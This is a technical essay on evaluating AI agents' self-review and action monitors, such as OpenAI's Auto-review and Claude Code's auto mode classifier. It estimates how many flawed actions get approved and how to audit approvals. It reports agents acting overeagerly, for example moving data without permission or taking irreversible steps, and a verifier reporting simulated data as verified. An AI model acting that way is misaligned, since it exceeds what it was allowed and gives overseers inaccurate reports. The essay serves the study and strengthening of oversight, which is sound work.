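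A later experiment suggests that asking a model to audit its work is often not enough to make it correct an error in its reasoning. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong claim into a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. They then repeated the request with the same claim also presented as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. Depending on the model and task, this raised the share of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points, with a significant gain in 10 of 12 combinations. On ordering puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B went from never identifying the error to identifying it in 93% of them.

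Seeing the claim twice doesn't explain most of this. When the researchers repeated the claim inside the model's own reasoning, the correction rate rose by only 7 points. A general warning that its previous thoughts might contain errors cut Qwen2.5-72B's correction rate from 17% to 3%.

Chen, Su and colleagues used only 30 tasks per combination, all chosen because the model had failed to correct the claim without an audit request. They counted a correction only if the model explicitly rejected the claim. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, and relabelling made no significant difference to their final answers. This gap matters less for a review with a verdict field, since the harness needs the reviewer to object explicitly.

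Reasoning models did much better in both experiments. Tsui found little or no blind spot in most of them. A version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning corrected slightly more school maths errors in its own turn than in the user's. In a small check by Chen, Su and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 identified the wrong claim every time, whatever its label. The 64.5% average is a poor guide to agents built on current reasoning models. Their reviews may still be lenient, since Khullar and colleagues found inflated ratings in reasoning models too.

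### Errors the models made themselves

All these errors were planted. Tsui gathered errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and dataset.

The difference can be large. When the error was in the user's turn, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 89.5% of the planted school maths errors but only 6.4% of 172 errors of its own. Many of its own errors came from competition problems, but excluding the two hardest sets raised that rate to only 12.5%. This second estimate is very imprecise because only 64 errors remained.

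The figures are low partly because a model's own errors cluster in problems that are too hard for it, and these were errors it had already failed to correct once. Selecting uncorrected errors also fixes the correction rate in the model's own turn at zero, so the blind-spot formula can't measure anything here. The models could recognise at least 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors but hadn't corrected them. For the rest, it is unclear whether the model lacked the knowledge to see the error or failed to check the user's message too.

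Cuadron and Gupta's coding study showed that more capable models also miss many of their own errors when they review them in a fresh context. A fresh context can't remove a misunderstanding that the model has in every conversation.

It is also not enough for planted errors to resemble real ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training a model on planted errors didn't teach it to correct itself in multiplication, even though the planted errors covered nearly all the mistakes it made naturally. This evidence is indirect for evaluators because it concerns training, but it suggests that a model can handle a planted mistake and still miss the same mistake when it arises naturally.

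Newer models correct some of their own errors when they review their work. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when a simulator's errors would change a research recommendation. On review, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 of its initial choices and made 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15. These figures don't include reviews of the same choices in a fresh context, so they can't show whether the models reviewed the choices differently because they had made them.

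### When another model wrote the surrounding text

An evaluator with too few real examples might take another agent's runs and plant flaws in them. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what difference this makes in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. Seven models each wrote the beginning of a solution to a maths problem. LLaMA 3.1 405B planted an error in each beginning, and the model that wrote it then finished the solution. In the off-policy version, a different model wrote the beginning, and all seven continued from the same flawed text.

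For six of the models, the source of the text changed success rates on school maths problems by about 4 percentage points at most. The seventh, QwQ 32B Preview, solved 66.4% of problems when it had written the beginning itself and 24.0% when it hadn't. QwQ was trained to question its own reasoning as it goes, and Silver and colleagues found that it often didn't start doing so after text in an unfamiliar style. Borrowed runs could therefore make such a reviewer look much less careful than it is in live use.

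LLaMA planted the error in both versions, so these figures compare the text around the error, not who wrote it. The researchers warn that such errors may be unusually easy to spot, since the tested model would probably not have made them itself. The tested models all date from early 2025 or before, and they continued their solutions without a separate review step.

Recent models can sometimes tell that someone has inserted text into their turn. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted replies that contradicted a model's usual preferences, then asked the model whether it had written them. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing 9–35% of the inserted text, depending on where it appeared, and never denied writing a reply of its own. A reviewer that recognises a planted refund as someone else's work may judge it more strictly than a refund it proposed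 itself.

Asking the reviewer whether it wrote the proposal isn't a reliable check for this. In the same study, some models claimed successful coding runs as their own more readily than failed ones. Models that were only asked to continue a conversation almost never mentioned that a turn had been replaced, though several could detect the replacement when asked.

### Moving the review to a separate session

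If the conversation biases the reviewer, starting a new session should help. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors, and the same model reviewed them under four arrangements. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that matched a planted error.

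| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, once | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| New session with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| New session with the work alone | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

Review in a new session given only the work clearly beat a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single same-session review could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.26). The paper's first version reported a clear advantage over both, based on the first of three runs. In the second run, the single same-session review did better.

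The comparison also depends on which data Song includes. He left out one same-session run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that saved the results, so he couldn't confirm that the model had written them. With that run included, the new session's lead becomes significant (*p* = 0.043). Language further complicates the comparison because the same-session reviews were in Korean and the new-session reviews in English, while the scoring software compared both with Korean descriptions of the errors.

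Song planted all 150 errors, so his results don't show that a new session is useless for catching errors a model made itself. Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when models rated work they had produced themselves, which Song didn't test.

Song (2026) reanalysed the same Claude sessions in a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, and added models from other companies as reviewers. One new-session review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two new-session reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from a second viewpoint.

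### Testing an agent on its own past failures

None of these experiments fills all four cells of the authorship-and-position table for a current agent, but an evaluator with access to the agent's logs can. The evaluator first draws a random sample of first proposals, labels them by replay and keeps the flawed ones, regardless of the reviewer's original verdicts. Keeping only the flaws the reviewer missed would repeat the problem in Tsui's sample, where the correction rate in the original position was zero by construction. The evaluator also needs sound proposals, ideally from other runs of the same tasks.

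Next, the evaluator restores each conversation to the moment just before the review and sends the live review prompt. The agent's messages, the tool results and the proposal must keep their original turns and formatting, because Wang and colleagues found that hidden tags added by their test software changed how often models recognised text as their own. The test is still worth running if the agent's private reasoning is missing from the log, because Khullar and colleagues found the bias even after removing that reasoning.

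For the fresh-context version, the evaluator puts the same conversation, airline rules and proposal into a user's message in a new session. If this reviewer receives fewer facts, the missing information could explain any difference. The review question must also stay the same, because its wording may affect the result. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that Gemini predicted success for 77% of its finished tasks when only 22% had succeeded, and that asking agents to look for bugs tended to produce more accurate estimates.

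Finally, the evaluator puts planted flaws through both versions. Suppose the airline agent's reviewer produces these invented results:

| | Flagged in the original position | Flagged in a fresh context |
|---|---|---|
| 100 own flaws | 30 | 45 |
| 100 planted flaws | 70 | 75 |
| 100 sound proposals | 5 | 6 |

A typical test, with planted flaws in a fresh context, would give a catch rate of 75%, but the live review catches only 30% of the agent's own flaws. Moving the review to a fresh context would raise that to 45% with almost no extra false alarms. That leaves a gap of 30 points even when both kinds of flaw are reviewed in a fresh context, so the agent's own flaws are harder for it to recognise.

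Comparing the verdicts on each flaw shows more than comparing the totals. Suppose the reviewer flagged 25 of 100 of its own flaws in both positions, 20 only in the fresh context, 5 only in the original position and 50 in neither. The 20 look like failures to check, since the reviewer objected to the same proposals in the fresh context. Some of them may be due to chance, because a model can give different verdicts on identical input, as the 5 flagged only in the original position suggest. Running each review several times would show which differences persist.

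The 50 flaws that the reviewer missed in both positions need another test. For example, if the agent proposed cancelling a ticket that can't be cancelled under its fare rule, the evaluator can quote the rule beside the call and ask the reviewer whether the call breaks it. If the reviewer now objects, it was able to apply the rule but hadn't found it or compared it with the call. If it still approves, it probably can't apply the rule correctly, and a fresh context won't help.

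The evaluator has to collect new failures whenever the developer changes the agent's model. The old failures came from the previous model, and the new model may judge them more strictly than its own.

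## From an approval rate to the number of flawed actions let through

An operator can read the approval rate from the logs and plant flaws to measure the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. The operator can then use all three rates to estimate how many flawed actions the review let through.

### The equation and three ways to use it

Let *p* be the flaw rate, *c* the catch rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *R* the rejection rate, the share of first proposals that the review stops. If every flag stops the action and every review returns a verdict, *R* is 100% minus the approval rate.

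The rejected proposals are of two kinds. Flawed proposals make up *p* of the total, and the reviewer catches *c* of them. Sound proposals make up the remaining 1 − *p*, and the reviewer wrongly flags *f* of those. Therefore:

*R* = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Solving for the flaw rate gives:

*p* = (*R* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

The numerator is the rejection rate minus the rate that false alarms alone would produce. The denominator is the reviewer's rejection rate for flawed proposals minus its rejection rate for sound ones.

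Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of prevalence and gave the correction, now called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it as above, calling *c* sensitivity and 1 − *f* specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' work.

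The operator usually cares most about the actions that ran. The flawed share of approvals is:

*p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *R*)

This divides the flawed proposals that the reviewer missed by everything it approved.

The equation also sets an upper limit on the catch rate. Every flawed proposal the reviewer catches is one it rejects, so *pc* is at most *R*, and *c* is at most *R*/*p*. If 10% of proposals are flawed and the reviewer rejects 3% of all proposals, it catches at most 30% of the flawed ones, even if it never raises a false alarm.

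The same limit also means that *p* is at most *R*/*c*. Users of Claude Code reject 3% of permission requests, and Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. If users refuse dangerous commands at the same rate as the testers, up to 22% of the requests could be dangerous. The true share is surely far lower, because people also refuse harmless commands, but the 97% approval rate doesn't rule out 22%.

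### Ten thousand reviewed actions

Suppose the airline agent's reviewer handles 10,000 proposed actions, rejects 3% of them and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table shows how many flawed actions the reviewer would let through at different catch rates.

| Catch rate | Flawed actions | Flawed and rejected | Sound and rejected | Flawed and approved | Flawed share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
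| 60% | 339 | 203 | 97 | 136 | 1.4% |
| 20% | 1,053 | 211 | 89 | 842 | 8.7% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 250 | 50 | 4,750 | 49% |

With a 60% catch rate, the flaw rate is (3% − 1%) / (60% − 1%), or 3.39%. That is about 339 flawed actions in 10,000, and the reviewer approves 40% of them, or about 136. With a 20% catch rate, the same log would contain about six times as many flawed approvals.

Reading the rejected actions would hardly help the operator choose between the first two rows, because about 203 of the 300 rejections are correct in one and 211 in the other. The rows differ almost entirely in their approvals.

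The estimate also depends on the false-alarm rate, *f*. With the catch rate fixed at 60%, the estimate would be 200 flawed approvals if *f* were zero, 69 if it were 2%, and zero if it were 3%, because false alarms would then account for every rejection. It is easy to mismeasure *f* by one percentage point, especially in a small test.

### When the estimate breaks down

*R* is a weighted average of *c* and *f*, so it lies between them. If the operator measures a false-alarm rate of 4% and a rejection rate of 3%, the formula gives a negative number of flaws. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that this often happens in practice. The cause may be chance or a test that doesn't represent live use.

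The formula is also unreliable when the catch rate is close to the false-alarm rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply. If the rejection rate in the example were 3.2% instead of 3%, the estimated number of flawed actions would rise from 339 to 373 with a 60% catch rate, and from 5,000 to 5,500 with a 5% catch rate. If *c* and *f* are equal, the reviewer rejects the same share of proposals however many are flawed, so the log can't be used to estimate the flaw rate.

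A reviewer that rejects nothing is just as uninformative. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automated quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations, though a human analyst confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. When *R* is zero, the formula returns zero or less, whatever the true flaw rate.

The gate passed all 220 conversations in one set because the developers had built it to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A language model also scored each conversation and noted a suspected bug in 125 of them, but the gate did not use its scores. An evaluator who measured the catch rate from the model's notes and the rejection rate from the gate would be combining figures for two different reviewers.

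The catch rate must also count the same cases as the rejection rate. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the correction with a gate that flags 10% of cases and catches about a fifth of problems, which implies that 29–56% of cases have a defect. They present this range only as a rough indication, partly because their catch rate counts recurring patterns of failure rather than individual cases.

### Catch rates that differ by type of action

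A single average catch rate can lead to a badly wrong estimate even if the evaluator measured it perfectly. Suppose the 10,000 actions consist of 8,000 booking changes and 2,000 refunds. The reviewer catches 95% of flawed booking changes but only 25% of flawed refunds, and its false-alarm rate is 1% for both. An evaluator who plants equal numbers of flawed booking changes and flawed refunds will measure an average catch rate of 60%.

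| | Actions | Rejected | Catch rate | Estimated flaws | Flawed and approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking changes | 8,000 | 160 | 95% | 85 | 4 |
| Refunds | 2,000 | 140 | 25% | 500 | 375 |
| Sum of the two | 10,000 | 300 | – | 585 | 379 |
| Estimate from the average | 10,000 | 300 | 60% | 339 | 136 |

The average misses nearly two thirds of the flawed approvals because most of the agent's real flaws are in refunds, where the reviewer is weakest. Edwards and colleagues recommend letting the two rates vary between groups in such cases. The operator would apply the formula to each type of action and add up the results. This requires enough planted flaws of each type to measure the reviewer's catch rate for that type.

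### Carrying the uncertainty through

The catch rate and false-alarm rate are estimated from samples, so their sampling errors add uncertainty to the result. In one of Edwards and colleagues' examples, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In an earlier study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so a simple 95% interval would run from below zero to nearly 10%. By their formula, about four fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the earlier study.

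Simulation is a practical way to carry the errors through to the corrected rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it to correct a classifier that judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The researchers had calibrated the classifier on 70 similar pairs and 94 dissimilar ones. They resampled the papers 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sensitivity and specificity from the range that the calibration results allowed and recalculating the corrected rate. They used the middle 95% of the results as the interval and set negative estimates to zero.

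For the airline agent, the evaluator would resample whole runs to vary *R* and draw new values of *c* and *f* from the test results. If the 60% catch rate comes from 100 planted flaws and the 1% false-alarm rate from 1,000 sound copies, the interval around the estimate of 136 flawed approvals is roughly 75 to 220, even if the 10,000 actions are treated as independent. With 100 sound copies, one of them flagged, the interval is zero to about 275. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly because it assumes a normal distribution, which is another reason to simulate.

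These intervals don't account for the error from testing a reviewer on planted flaws instead of the agent's own. Reviewers often catch a smaller share of the agent's own flaws, so a reviewer that catches 60% in a test may catch only 20% in use, which the table shows would mean 842 flawed approvals.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox that restricts which files it can change and blocks network access. It has to ask for approval to do anything outside the sandbox. In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends these requests to a separate reviewer agent instead of the user, so the results aren't self-review rates. According to the product's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees a compact transcript and the exact request but not the main agent's hidden reasoning.

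*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of these escalated actions. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent was overeager, for example by moving data without permission or doing something irreversible. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer denied seven, and Codex then found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

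OpenAI also gives an "effective approval rate" of 99.93% for all actions. Most of those actions never reached the reviewer, so this figure measures how rarely Auto-review interferes with Codex's work and isn't useful in the equation.

Suppose all seven denials were right. If the reviewer catches 90.3% of flawed requests, there were about 7.8 flawed requests (7 / 0.903), and it approved about one of them. If it catches only 30%, there were about 23, and it approved about 16. The approval rate would be the same in both cases, though OpenAI's results don't point to a catch rate as low as 30%.

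However, the denials may well have been wrong. Trębacz and colleagues measured the 99.1% approval rate on requests that users had approved. If the users were right, the reviewer's 0.9% denial rate is a false-alarm rate, and 720 sound requests would produce six or seven denials. Seven denials would then be no evidence of any flawed requests. But user approval is weak evidence that a request was sound, because Anthropic's testers let through many dangerous commands. The reviewer may have been right to deny some of the requests that users had approved.

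Even if the illustrative seven denials were a real count, the number of flawed approvals would remain very uncertain. Chance alone would allow a long-run denial rate between about 0.4% and 2.0%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.9% and a catch rate of 30%, there could be from zero to about 19 flawed approvals.

The 90.3% might not hold for real requests either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for a similar system, in which a separate classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions. The classifier caught 94.3% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data but 83% of 52 real overeager actions. An employee had refused each real action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out flaws that nobody noticed. The two sets also contain different kinds of flaw, so the gap can't be attributed to realism alone. In OpenAI's illustration, a catch rate of 83% would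 still leave only about one flawed approval if every denial was right.

A reviewer that approves 99% of requests rarely interrupts the agent, and its correct rejections make up at most 1% of requests. If 5% of requests were flawed, it must have missed at least four fifths of them, but if only 0.1% were flawed, it could have caught them all. Telling these cases apart requires a flaw rate or a catch rate from live use. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by early August 2026, so the April figures may not describe the current reviewer.

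### Auditing a random sample of approvals

The most direct way to check the estimate is to label a random sample of approved actions, by replay or with an expert's help. In the airline example, the reviewer approved 9,700 actions. A random sample of 300 of them should contain about four flawed actions if the catch rate is 60% and about 26 if it is 20%, so an audit of this size can easily distinguish the two rates.

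It may also find none. If the true flawed share of approvals is *q*, the chance that *n* independent approvals are all sound is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *q* that makes this chance 5%:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the short version, the rule of three, for samples of more than 30 in which no patient had a given side effect. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 300 approvals without a flaw, the bound is 3/300, or 1%, which allows up to 97 flawed actions among the 9,700. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 approvals without a flaw. An operator who wants more confidence can replace the 0.05, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* suggests for early clinical trials. Using 0.01, for 99% confidence, raises the bound for 300 approvals to about 1.5%.

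An audit that finds no flaws would also count against the 60% estimate. If 1.4% of approvals were flawed, a sample of 300 would have only about a 1.5% chance of containing none. If an audit did find none, the reviewer may catch more flaws than the test suggested, or the false-alarm rate may be higher than 1%, in which case fewer of the rejected actions were flawed.

If the audit finds the expected four flaws, the flawed share could still be from about 0.4% to 3.4%, or 35 to 330 actions. This range is wider than the formula's, but the audit doesn't depend on planted flaws resembling real ones.

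Auditors miss flaws too. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 of the ordering agent's conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and most of their disagreements were over real defects that one of them had missed. If an auditor notices only half of the flaws, finding none in 300 approvals gives an upper bound of 2%, instead of 1%, on the share of approvals that are flawed.

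### Sampling the costliest actions more heavily

A uniform sample contains few rare actions, including those that could do the most harm. Suppose 500 of the 9,700 approvals are large refunds. A uniform sample of 300 approvals would include about 15 of them. If all 15 are sound, up to 18% of the large refunds, or about 90, could still be wrong.

The operator can instead divide the approvals into groups, called strata, and audit 150 large refunds and 150 other actions. If the audit finds no flaws, the upper bound on wrong refunds would be about 2%, or ten refunds. The bound for the other 9,200 actions would rise from about 1% to 2%. This split is worthwhile if a wrong refund costs far more than a wrong seat change. The operator can label every action of a type that is rare and serious enough.

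The operator then scales the results up to the full groups, as with separate samples of approved and rejected proposals. Each audited refund represents about 3.3 approved refunds, and each of the other audited actions represents about 61. Edwards and colleagues used the same kind of weighting in their HIV example to account for the 19 of 244 participants who refused a test.

Suppose the audit finds six wrong refunds and one flaw among the other 150 actions. The estimate is then 20 wrong refunds and 61 other flawed approvals, or 81 in total. The 61 is based on a single flaw, so the true number could be as low as 2 or as high as about 340. The range for refunds is much narrower, at 7 to 43.

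## Telling useful reviews from empty ones

Flagging an action stops it, but the agent usually proposes another, which may be right, wrong in the same way, or wrong in a new way. So a review can catch many flaws and still leave the agent's work no better, or make it worse.

### Repairs and damage

An evaluator can sort reviewed proposals by whether each was right before the review and whether the result was right afterwards. Right stays right, wrong becomes right (a repair), wrong stays wrong, or right becomes wrong (damage). Only repairs and damage change accuracy. If *A₀* is the accuracy of first proposals, *r* the repair rate and *d* the damage rate, the final accuracy is:

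*A₁* = *A₀* + (1 − *A₀*)*r* − *A₀d*

The review raises accuracy only if *r*/*d* is greater than *A₀*/(1 − *A₀*), where *r* is the share of flawed proposals it repairs, *d* is the share of sound proposals it spoils, and *A₀* is the share of first proposals that are right. If half of the first proposals are right, *r* only has to exceed *d*, but if 98% are right, *r* has to be more than 49 times *d*. For example, if 20 of an agent's 1,000 proposals are flawed and the review repairs ten of them, spoiling ten of the 980 sound proposals, just over 1%, cancels the gain.

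In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write their reasoning, then a reflection on whether it is reliable, then a final answer, which may be "I don't know". The table shows what one of these models, based on Qwen2.5-7B, did with its first drafts on 3,220 maths and common-sense questions. It leaves out 19 responses without a readable draft.

| First draft | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | "I don't know" | Total |
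|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2,399 | 22 | 33 | 2,454 |
| Wrong | 82 | 455 | 210 | 747 |

The repair rate was 11.0% and the damage rate 0.9%. The model also withdrew 33 right answers, so the number of right answers rose by only 27 (82 − 22 − 33), or 0.8 percentage points. The number of wrong answers fell much more, from 747 to 477, mainly because the model withdrew 210 of them. Withdrawals matter for agents too, since an airline would rather have a human handle a doubtful refund than have it go to the wrong card. An evaluator should count withdrawals of right and wrong proposals separately.

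In its reflections, the model recognised far more errors than it fixed. It endorsed only about 11% of wrong drafts (averaged over the four question sets). That catch rate, near 89%, would make the review look excellent, yet 61% of wrong drafts still led to wrong final answers. In one example, the model is asked to solve *x*² − 4 = 0 and records only 2. Its reflection points out that there are two roots, but its final answer is still 2.

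Huang, Yu and colleagues trained versions of a model with one, two and three cycles of reflection and tested them on school maths. With each added cycle, the share of wrong drafts that the model approved on reflection fell, from 11% to 8% and then 6%, but so did the share of all questions it answered correctly, from 85.0% to 80.4% and then 77.9%. A developer who compared the versions only by how often they approved wrong drafts would have picked the least accurate one.

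*MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested self-correction without special training. Five models answered college-level materials science questions, checked their answers for problems and then revised them. The revisions improved 233 answers and worsened 342. The repair and damage rates below are back-calculated from the models' accuracy on the 1,025 questions without images.

| | First answers right | Repair rate | Damage rate | Change in accuracy |
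|---|---|---|---|---|
| REIN (Qwen2.5-7B) | 76% | 11% | 0.9% | +0.8 points |
| MatSciBench (five models) | 67% | about 14% | about 10% | −2.1 points |

The MatSciBench models fixed a larger share of their errors but still lost accuracy, because they had twice as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to fix. The models, questions and options differed between the two studies, so the table doesn't show that training caused the difference. In about 70% of the spoiled answers, the model had reported a problem that didn't exist. The net loss was larger on easy questions (2.6 points) than on hard ones (1.1), as the formula predicts. Of the wrong answers that stayed wrong, 56% were unchanged and 28% were replaced with a different wrong answer.

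### Reviews that repeat the first answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep working on it. In *First Try Matters* (October 2025), Kang, Deng and colleagues measured what this extra work achieves. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. Another language model marked every line where a response reached a possible answer, and the researchers counted everything after the first such line as reflection. Human reviewers checked 426 of the marked answers and judged 94% of them correct.

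The researchers compared each answer with the one before it. A reflection was confirmatory if it kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one, and corrective if it changed a wrong answer to a right one. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. Reflections used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

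The 2% is a share of all reflections, including those that only repeat an answer, so it doesn't measure how often the models repair their errors. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 problems right at the first attempt, then gives five further answers to each problem. If four wrong answers become right, only 0.8% of the 500 reflections are corrective, but the model has repaired 13% of its 30 errors. The models also reflected more on easier problems, where there was less to correct.

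The confirmatory group also combines reviews that repeat a right answer, where the only harm is the extra tokens used, with reviews that repeat a wrong one, which amounts to rubber-stamping. An evaluator needs to report these separately.

Reflection may have benefits that a count of corrections doesn't measure. Kang and colleagues trained two other models on solutions containing different amounts of reflection. Training on solutions with six candidate answers instead of one raised accuracy by about 4 points, and nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. An agent trained on careful reviews might likewise make better first proposals, which its revision rate wouldn't show.

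These results concern answers to maths problems, not agent actions. Agents that can test their work may gain much more, as Luo and colleagues' terminal agents did, but other agents gain little. *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (2026) reports that having a language model reflect on tool results substantially changed how an agent worked, but improved its output only modestly under a fixed limit on retries.

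Agents can also fail to carry out a sound proposal. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) compares an agent with an edited version of itself on the same tasks and random seeds, so each pair of runs is identical until the two agents diverge. In one pair, the original agent settles on a sensible action, then second-guesses it ("Wait", "However", "Actually") until it reaches the token limit, while the edited agent acts. The original agent averaged 18.2 steps per run without an action, compared with 15.2 for the edited one. A log that records only executed actions would omit these abandoned proposals.

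### When confirmation is worth something

A review can be useful even when it approves a sound action and so doesn't improve accuracy. If the airline agent looks up the fare rule before each of 200 permitted cancellations and approves them all, the lookups are still useful provided the agent would have stopped a cancellation that the rule forbade.

Planting a flaw, such as a non-refundable fare, in copies of the proposed actions can show whether the review really checks them. Its approvals came from a real check if it flags 120 of 200 flawed copies, and were empty if it flags none.

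*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) argues that some apparent checking is empty because it never changes the answer. It examines 1,704 late reasoning steps that its method had classed as confabulated, drawn from 314 responses. The model's preferred answer never changed during these steps, and in 90.1% of them the probability of that answer moved by less than 0.001. The paper argues that genuine verification should have led to at least one revision.

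That argument is convincing only if a fair number of the 314 answers were wrong, because a careful checker would also have left correct answers alone. A better test would put a known error into an answer and see whether the same kind of step removes it.

### Evidence, conditions and contradictions

The text of a review can suggest whether the agent checked anything. An evaluator can look for new evidence, such as the result of a lookup made during the review. The review should also name a specific condition that would make the action wrong. For example, anyone can verify the claim "the payment record shows card 4471, and the call refunds 4471", while "The refund is correct" could accompany any call. If the log contains evidence against the proposed action, the review should use it.

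In the failed runs described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, agents often didn't act on contradicting evidence. Of the 68 runs with such evidence, 41 had it in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifier, for example, noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs.

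In 32 of the 68 runs, the evidence was already available when the error first appeared, so a review at that moment could have used it. Agents later replanned, retried or responded in some other way in 34 of the 95 failed runs, but never fully removed the error. They typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. An evaluator should therefore check whether a revision corrects the belief as well as the action.

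These figures are based on a language model's annotations, with no measure of how well they agree with human annotations. The study also covers only failed runs, so it leaves out cases where an agent used the evidence and succeeded. Agents in general probably ignore contradictions less often than these runs suggest.

A useful review must also do more than notice that something is wrong. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into three stages and tests two models on 1,821 recorded agent runs. Detection means deciding whether the run contains a failure, localisation means finding the steps where it occurs, and diagnosis means identifying its cause. For the misdirected refund, a full answer would identify the card number as the error and explain that the agent used a card on the account without checking which one had been used to pay.

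| Stage | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (accuracy) | 95% | 94% |
| Localisation (overlap with the true steps, 0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Diagnosis, given the true steps (judge's score, 0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Passed all three in sequence | under 30% | under 30% |

The detection scores are less impressive than they look because the researchers kept only runs in which their detectors had found a failure. A model that always answered yes would score almost perfectly. The scores roughly measure how often a model catches failures, but not how often it reports one where there is none.

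Performance on the later stages is linked to what an agent does next. In a separate test, Huang, Cheng and colleagues gave agents a past failure to learn from and recorded whether they avoided a similar one. For errors in single steps, agents avoided the failure 48.5% of the time when the underlying model had passed all three stages on the past run, and 37.3% of the time otherwise. Based on the published counts, the rate was about 21% when the model had found the right steps but misdiagnosed the cause. These results don't establish causation, because harder failures may be both harder to diagnose and harder to avoid. The models were also reviewing finished runs, not proposed actions.

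*Group-Reflective Self-Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a rubric that scores reflections from 0 to 3. A good reflection identifies the decisive action, fits the outcome, refers only to steps that took place and gives concrete advice. A reasonable but generic reflection scores at most 1. An evaluator could use a similar rubric for reviews of single actions, but a detailed, accurate review can still have no effect on what the agent does.

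### Deleting, replacing and swapping the review

An evaluator can test whether a review affected an action by changing the review and running the agent again from the same point. This is simple when a separate gate reviews each call, because the first proposal would have run as written without the gate, so replaying it gives the outcome without review. When the agent reviews its proposal in its own reasoning or in the conversation, the evaluator has to restore the state from before the final action, edit the review and let the agent continue.

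In the invented example below, the agent proposed a refund to the wrong card, reviewed the proposal, and then refunded the right card. The evaluator continues the conversation 100 times with each version of the review.

| What stands in place of the review | Runs that refund the right card |
|---|---|
| The original review | 80 |
| Nothing, only a request for the final call | 35 |
| A fixed approval ("The action is correct") | 20 |
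| A review of an unrelated proposal | 40 |
| "Try again" | 55 |

Even with the original review in place, 20 of the 100 runs ended differently from the logged one, so a single rerun without the review in which the agent picks the wrong card proves little. The evaluator has to compare many runs with the review against many without it. Here the review raised the success rate by 45 points, from 35% to 80%. A bare request to try again accounts for 20 of those points, which leaves 25 for the review's content. With 100 runs per version, the 95% interval for that 25-point gain is about 12 to 38 points.

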